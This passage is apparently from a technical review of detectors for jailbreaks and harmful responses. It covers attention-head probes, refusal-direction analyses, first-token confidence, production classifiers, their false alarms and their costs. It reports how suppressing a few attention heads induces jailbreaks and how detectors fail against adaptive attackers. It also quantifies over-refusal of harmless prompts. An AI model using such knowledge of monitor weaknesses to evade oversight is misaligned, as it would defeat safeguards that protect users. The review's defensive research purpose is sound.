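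Accuracy depends heavily on how different the harmful and benign prompts look. With Llama 3.1 8B, AISA correctly classified 98.9% of a dataset that mixes nine kinds of jailbreak with ordinary instructions, but only 78.9% of one that mixes forbidden questions with harmless questions that sound dangerous. The probes were trained on examples from both datasets, so unfamiliar data can't explain the gap. They may be responding partly to the form of a jailbreak, as Sorokoletova and colleagues' classifier responded to the form of a poem.

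The labels indicate whether a prompt has harmful intent, not whether the model answers it. The test also leaves out GCG, the attack used in much of the evidence on attention, because Song and colleagues consider its suffixes resource-intensive to produce and easy to disrupt.

### Heads that keep responding during a jailbreak

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examines what happens in the attention heads when an attack succeeds. The analysis required pairs in which a model refused a plainly worded request but answered a jailbreak version of it. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 176 such pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

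Their score for each head, s, resembles the one that Huang and colleagues used, but it keeps its sign, so a push away from refusal counts as negative. They measure it at the end of the instruction, using a refusal direction r that they trace back from a middle layer to that head. They then compare the distributions of s for benign, plain harmful and jailbreak prompts. The measure is an overlap coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. Heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and benign prompts fall into three classes:

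| Class | Score when the jailbreak succeeds | Heads in Llama 3 8B | Heads in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-salient | Stays similar | 80 | 43 |
| Safety-aligned | Rises | 17 | 19 |
| Adversarially compromised | Falls | 21 | 20 |

In Llama 3, 97 of the 118 heads keep or strengthen their response to the harmful request even though the model answers it. The compromised heads are mostly in the first four layers, and the safety-aligned heads are mostly in the middle layers.

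Yin and colleagues tested whether the compromised heads matter by pushing the heads' outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised attack success from 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to cause a jailbreak, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

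Calling the surviving signal "robust" overstates its strength. During successful attacks, the average strength of the refusal signal in Llama 2's middle layers was 44% lower than on plain harmful requests. In Llama 3 it was 28% lower. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced it by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3.

Yin and colleagues also calculated how much each token contributes to a head's score. Leaving aside a correction for the head's normal level, this is

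contribution = attention weight × (value vector · r)

In the "process" example, "kill" contributes 0.7 × 1 and "process" contributes 0.3 × −2. The compromised and safety-aligned heads responded similarly to the words of the harmful request. But the attacker's added text made strongly negative contributions to the compromised heads and strongly positive ones to the safety-aligned heads.

A safety-aligned head may therefore be responding more to the attack's wording than to the harm. Harmless requests written in the same jailbreak templates would help separate the two, but the comparison doesn't include any. As with Huang and colleagues' scores, a change could also come from the attention weights or the value vectors.

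### A detector without training

Yin and colleagues' detector uses outputs from across the model, not only these classes. It projects each output onto the refusal direction and standardises the result against benign prompts. Outputs whose scores overlap by less than 0.3 between harmful and benign prompts become candidates. For each new prompt, the detector averages the highest candidate scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

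This detector is called training-free because no classifier learns weights from the data, but it still needs labeled prompts to select the candidates, the number of scores to average and the threshold. For Llama 3 8B, it averages 875 of 1,055 candidate scores, far more than AISA's 16 heads. The model has only 1,024 heads, so some of the candidates must come from other components or positions.

The researchers tested the detector on ten benchmarks using macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for benign ones. They weighted the benchmarks by size:

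| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Internal detector, Llama 3 8B | 0.888 |
| WildGuard | 0.880 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.877 |
| Internal detector, Qwen 7B | 0.860 |
| Internal detector, Llama 2 7B | 0.752 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.666 |

Llama 3 8B is the only one of the seven models on which the internal detector beat WildGuard overall. The detector's lead was largest on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, where it scored 0.804 against WildGuard's 0.707. WildGuard did better on all three adversarial benchmarks, including WildJailbreak, where it scored 0.978 against the detector's 0.943.

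### False alarms on harmless prompts

High scores on these benchmarks can hide a serious problem with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Yin and colleagues used about 1,000 of the hardest prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke needless refusals, to compare four methods on Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Harmless prompts flagged or refused |
|---|---|
| Internal detector | 58% |
| The model's own refusals | 67% |
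| CAST, which uses hidden states | 71% |
| GradientCuff, which uses gradients | 95% |

The internal detector has the fewest false alarms, but it would still block more than half of these prompts. These prompts are unusually difficult, so the false alarm rate on ordinary requests should be much lower.

AISA looks far better on OKTest, where it wrongly flagged three of 300 harmless prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. But when Song and colleagues used it as a full defence, the same model refused 62 of the 300. The model would probably have refused some of these even without AISA.

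The number rose to 88 when forced refusal started at a score of 0.5 instead of 0.85. This implies at least 26 harmless prompts scored between 0.5 and 0.85, many more than the three errors in the detection test, which may have used a higher threshold. Either way, the detector's error rate is a poor guide to how often the defended model refuses harmless requests.

### Comparisons within and across papers

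Several researchers have compared internal signals on the same prompts, but few included attention weights:

| Source | Signals compared | What they predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are You Reading the Right Thing* | Attention weights and hidden states | Prompt injections | Weights best on successful attacks, a hidden-state probe best on failed ones |
| Chuang and colleagues | Attention weights and hidden states | Hallucinations | Depends on the task and the type of test |
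| Weng and colleagues | Attention outputs and feed-forward outputs | Harmful prompts | Attention outputs better |
| Song and colleagues | Head outputs and 14 other positions | Harmful prompts | Best heads' outputs better |
| Yin and colleagues | Mainly head outputs, against gradients and hidden states | Harmful prompts | Their own detector better on average |

None of these comparisons tests attention weights against head outputs on harmful or jailbreak prompts. The fixed-weights example shows why head outputs could be a better signal, but not how often heads behave that way.

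Figures from different papers can't be compared directly. Attention Tracker's AUROC of 0.949 on successful injections, AISA's accuracy of 91.9% and the training-free detector's macro-F1 of 0.888 are based on different measures, labels, models and prompts.

AISA and the training-free detector are hard to compare even on a shared benchmark. On WildGuardTest, AISA reached 89.1% accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, while the training-free detector had a macro-F1 of 0.820 with Llama 3 8B. Both rely on similar internal signals, so the gap may come from the model, the metric or the training data. Song and colleagues credit half of AISA's success to the prompts they trained it on.

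## Attention detectors compared with classifiers that read the output

Before a model starts responding, its attention weights can give only indirect evidence of what it will write. Once it has started, a classifier can read the text itself. The alternatives to an attention detector therefore depend on how much of the response the model has written when the detector raises an alarm.

### What a detector can know at each stage

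| Stage | What becomes available | Detectors that can act at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first response token | The prompt, the model's internal values at every prompt token, and the probabilities of possible first tokens | Attention Tracker, BASIS, AISA, prompt classifiers |
| After some response tokens | The start of the response and the internal values at its tokens | The 72-feature classifiers for prose and poetry, classifiers that read text as it appears |
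| After the full response | The rest of the response | Llama Guard and WildGuard, when they judge responses |

Attention weights have an advantage over the prompt's text for predicting a harmful response, because they come from the model that is about to answer. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, and 159 of those did so from only one model. A classifier that reads only the prompt gives it the same label for all seven models, so for each of those 159 prompts the label is wrong for at least one model. Attention weights can differ between models, so a detector that uses them can label the same prompt differently for each model.

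Randomness limits how well any detector can predict a harmful answer before the model responds, however. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset get a harmful answer 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Even a detector given these exact probabilities would have an AUROC of only 0.80. A classifier that reads the response doesn't have this limit, because it runs after the tokens have been sampled.

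Attention weights lose their advantage once there is a response to read, because they add no evidence beyond the model and the text. Anyone with the model could recompute the weights at each response token from the prompt and the response so far. The weights may still make some things easier to detect, such as harm in a response that uses coded language.

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) presents OutGuard, a detector for models that take both images and text. It reads hidden states and tries to separate harmful answers from refusals, cautionary answers and answers to benign prompts. Li and Zhan write that it can decide before the model produces its output, but they define its input as the hidden states of all the output tokens, so it has to wait for the response.

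### The same 50 tokens

Sorokoletova and colleagues trained classifiers on attention from the first 50 response tokens, and these predicted unsafe responses with AUROCs of 0.709 for prose and 0.722 for poetry. A fair comparison would use a classifier that reads the same 50 tokens, because a prompt classifier has no access to the response and would be too weak a baseline.

Even a very crude text classifier might do as well. Suppose it gives a low risk score to any response with a stock refusal phrase in its first 50 tokens and the same higher score to everything else. If no unsafe response contained such a phrase, the AUROC would be

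r + (1 − r) / 2

where r is the share of safe responses that do contain one. To match the attention classifier's 0.722 on poetry, r would have to be 0.44, or about 283 of the 637 safe responses. A trained text classifier could also use the content of the other responses.

The comparison should use the same token window for both detectors. A classifier that reads the full response has an unfair advantage over a detector that reads only 50 tokens, and a system that waits for the full response can't stop it early.

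Some attention detectors provide information that the response text can't. The detector by Zhong and colleagues finds the injected words in an outside document, whereas the response may show that the model followed an injection without showing which words to delete.

### How much part of a response reveals

Mishra and colleagues measured how well text classifiers perform when given the prompt alone, part of the response, or the full response. They used the 41,944 prompt–response pairs described earlier. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled a pair harmful if the response complied with a malicious intent.

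Two people also labeled 1,050 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of these, and the judge agreed with one of them on 95.4% and with the other on 92.6%. The judge agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other. But one person marked 161 responses as harmful, the other marked 103, and the judge marked 163, so the labels depend partly on how strict the annotator is.

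The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on the training pairs. Protect AI's detector and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detect prompt attacks. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are language models trained for moderation, and LAYA is a text encoder with a small decision component.

The main metric for the classifiers was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.036 because 3.56% of the test pairs are harmful.

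| Classifier after fine-tuning | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Protect AI | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Every classifier did better when it was given the response. With the response, Llama Guard 3 caught about 218 of the 249 harmful responses in the test set and raised about 73 false alarms. Prompt Guard 2, which had the highest F1 with the prompt alone, caught about 166 and raised about 196 false alarms.

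These figures probably exaggerate how much seeing the response helps a classifier. Mishra and colleagues trained every classifier on prompts with responses, then withheld the responses for the prompt-only test. Llama Guard's score of 0.052 may mostly reflect this mismatch between training and testing. A classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but the researchers didn't train one.

Fine-tuning also affected performance. Without it, no classifier had a precision above about 0.50, even with the full response, and AUPRCs ranged from 0.076 to 0.615. An attention detector trained on a dataset's own labels should therefore be compared with a text classifier trained on the same labels, because outperforming an off-the-shelf classifier would be weak evidence about which signal is better.

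### How early the text is enough

Mishra and colleagues tested how early the fine-tuned classifiers could decide by giving them between 0% and 100% of each response, in steps of 10%. With 30% of the response, they reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with no response to 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 with the full response. For the other four, most of the improvement came in the first 10%.

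These percentages correspond to different numbers of tokens depending on the length of the response. Thirty percent of a 60-token refusal is 18 tokens, while 30% of a 600-token answer is 180. A 50-token window would contain most of the refusal but only 8% of the answer. The length of the excerpt might also help a classifier, since a long excerpt can only come from a long response, and long responses are less likely to be refusals. A live system couldn't use this clue because it wouldn't know the response's final length. Testing at fixed numbers of tokens would solve both problems.

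A live system would also check each response several times and stop it at the first flag. If each of ten checks wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, the system would stop between 1% and 10% of them, depending on how much the flagged responses overlapped. Mishra and colleagues tested the excerpts separately rather than running a complete monitor, so they don't report how many safe responses such a monitor would stop.

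Mishra and colleagues cite a streaming monitor, trained specifically to classify incomplete responses, that reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.95 after reading about 18% of the response on average. It was trained on labels for individual tokens, so its result isn't directly comparable with theirs, but it suggests that a text classifier built for incomplete responses can do better than the excerpt results show.

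When a system stops a response partway, the user may already have seen some harmful text. Detection before the first token avoids this problem. The system can hold back the first tokens until the first check, which adds a short delay, but harmful text that comes later could still reach the user between checks.

### Confidence in the first token

A language model computes a probability for every possible first token before it writes anything. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use the highest of these probabilities, which they call the model's confidence, to detect jailbreak prompts. They expected the model to be less confident when a prompt makes its safety training conflict with other instructions, or takes a form that the training didn't cover.

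Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), has three steps:

1. It adds a short instruction before the user's prompt, such as a sentence telling the model that it is a good assistant.
2. It divides the scores of the possible first tokens by a temperature τ before the softmax.
3. It flags the prompt if the highest resulting probability is below a threshold.

The confidence is

c = max over i of exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + …)

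where zᵢ is the score of token i. Temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. In an example from the paper, one prompt gives three tokens scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. With τ = 1, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.79. With τ = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58. Raising the temperature lowers confidence more in the second case, which has two fairly strong alternatives instead of one.

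Chen and colleagues tested FJD on 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The jailbreaks used requests from AdvBench, and an equal number of benign prompts came from three other collections. The table gives average AUROCs over the six models. "Confidence only" includes the temperature but not the added instruction. Perplexity measures how improbable the prompt's wording is according to a model.

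| Jailbreaks | Confidence only | FJD | GradSafe | SmoothLLM | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Cipher | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Handwritten, conflicting instructions | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten, unfamiliar forms | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

FJD has the highest average in every row, and most of its advantage comes from the added instruction. On Vicuna 7B with AutoDAN, the instruction alone raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.79, and the temperature added only 0.01.

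Without the instruction, the signal can be reversed. On Vicuna 13B, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.05 for AutoDAN, so the model was nearly always more confident on the jailbreaks than on the benign prompts. This may help explain why next-token uncertainty did so poorly in the TERM experiments, which used no added instruction.

The researchers suggest that a jailbreak draws attention away from the instruction, so the instruction raises confidence less than it does on benign prompts. In a gradient-based analysis of Vicuna 7B, the instruction contributed more to the first token on benign prompts, which fits this explanation. FJD may therefore indirectly detect what Siska and Sankaran tried to measure from attention to a safety instruction.

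FJD needs no extra run of the model. On Llama 2, a set of benign prompts took 396 seconds with FJD and 394 seconds without a detector. GradSafe took 405 seconds and SmoothLLM took 1,568. The instruction FJD adds stays in the prompt, so it slightly changes the answers users receive.

FJD can also work on closed models whose providers return token probabilities. On ChatGPT-3.5, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 for jailbreaks developed on other models. Against attackers with full access to the detector and the protected model, Vicuna 7B, its AUROC was 0.48, about chance level. Attacks of the same kind developed on other models were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90.

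To be worth using, an attention detector that acts before the response should at least outperform FJD, which uses information available at the same point and is easier to run. The published results don't show whether any attention detector does, because they come from different models and prompts. They also don't show how well FJD predicts which jailbreaks will work, since it was tested on distinguishing jailbreak prompts from benign ones.

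### Classifiers in production

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed results on classifiers built for a commercial chatbot. These classifiers target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower category than most studies of attention cover.

The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response as the model generated it. Both were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

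In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this design could miss harm that was visible only when the prompt and response were read together. They replaced it with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then repeatedly reads it together with the response as the response grows. To reduce compute, they later added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's hidden states.

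Paid testers tried to find jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer:

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
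| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run the model. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the more compute-intensive classifier rarely has to run.

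The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the first system's rate of 0.019. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the testers' questions and payments changed between rounds.

Anthropic says that the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original. In the paper, however, 0.05% is the share of all production queries that the system flagged, and some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. The 87% reduction is relative to the published rate of 0.38% for the original system. In the paper's table, the researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and two of the later systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

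Still, the 0.05% rate, which comes from a month of production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, is low. Even if every flagged query was harmless, the system would wrongly refuse only about 500 queries in a million. A test on a few hundred benign prompts, like PADD's, couldn't establish a rate this low. The production figure doesn't include the share of harmful requests the system caught, because measuring that would require labeled traffic.

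### A probe and text classifiers on the same exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the hidden-state probe with classifiers that read text. They tested both on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks from people whose attempts they hadn't used for training. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The probe reads hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. At each token it computes a risk score. During training, the researchers average the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't mark a whole exchange as harmful:

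s̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In this test and in live use, they replace this average with an exponential moving average, which gives the newest tokens the most weight and requires storing only one number.

Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with an ordinary greeting, and the probe shouldn't learn to treat the greeting as harmful. The researchers therefore weight the training error at each token in proportion to exp(s̄ₜ), where s̄ₜ is the smoothed score at token t. If the smoothed scores at three tokens are −3, −2 and 4, the third gets 99.7% of the weight, so scoring the harmless opening as safe adds almost nothing to the training error.

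When it used all layers, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more benign scientific requests.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were. Hidden states therefore seem to help even when a good classifier can read the whole exchange. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

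This result does not show whether attention weights would help in the same way. The probe uses hidden states, which already include the outputs of the attention heads. To be useful in this system, attention weights would have to make detection better than the probe and the text classifier do together.

### Access and cost

| Signal | Who can use it | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Response text | Anyone who receives the response | Running a text classifier |
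| First-token probabilities | The operator, and customers if the provider returns them | Almost none |
| Hidden states | The operator | Almost none for a linear probe |
| Attention weights | The operator, using code that returns them | Slower attention code, or recomputing selected weights |

Outsiders can read a closed model's responses but not its attention weights, so an attention detector for such a model has to use the attention weights of a separate model, as Siska and Sankaran's does.

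Operators have full access to the model, but fast attention code computes the attention weights in small blocks and doesn't keep them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing*, a paper by Operant AI researchers, compares five detectors. Attention Tracker was the only one that always required slower code.

Storing every head's full attention table is impractical for long exchanges. For a 20,000-token exchange, each table has 400 million entries. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so its tables would take about 820 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Kawasaki and Lee suggested computing the last row of each table on its own, and those rows would take about 41 megabytes in total.

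A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many.

Models with full attention in only some layers, such as Qwen3.6, provide fewer attention weights for a detector to use. Attackers can also influence attention, because they write some of the text the model attends to.

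### The missing comparison

No published test appears to compare attention weights with a classifier that reads the response, using the same prompts and the same labels for harmful answers. Siska and Sankaran compared their detector with GPT-4 but gave GPT-4 only the prompts. The TERM experiments compared attention entropy with next-token uncertainty on the same runs, but their labels were based on whether a prompt came from a jailbreak dataset, not on whether the answer was harmful.

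The closest comparison is for BASIS, which Qin and colleagues tested against classifiers that read the prompt. Under developer instruction L0, BASIS blocked 12% of the attacks that Qwen3-8B would have resisted, while Protect AI's classifier blocked 89% and a language model asked to detect injections blocked 94%. The latter two only look for an injection, so they can't identify which injections will fail.

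A classifier that read the response would be much harder to beat. Qin and colleagues labeled each outcome by applying fixed rules to the response, so a detector that applied the same rules would match every label. BASIS can't be more accurate than that, but it makes its prediction before the model writes anything.

A direct test would record several models' responses to the same prompts, then train detectors at three points: before the response, after 50 tokens and at the end. At each point, a text classifier would read all the text so far, while other detectors would use hidden states or the attention weights of individual heads. The comparison before the response would also include FJD. The test would train every detector on the same examples and compare them at the same false-positive rate on harmless prompts, including some as long and elaborate as the jailbreaks.

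The researchers would then add attention weights to a detector that already uses the text and hidden states. If the detector improved, the weights would be providing useful information that it had not obtained from the other signals. Testing on attacks left out of training would show whether the improvement depends on recognising familiar attacks. Using human labels, or a judge unrelated to the text classifier, would prevent the classifier from scoring higher by reproducing patterns in the judge's labels.

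The test would also have to be large. An AUROC of 0.90 measured on 100 harmful and 100 safe responses has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the test could miss a modest improvement. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about 0.014. At the rate of harmful responses in Mishra and colleagues' data, collecting 1,000 of them would take about 27,000 prompt–response pairs.
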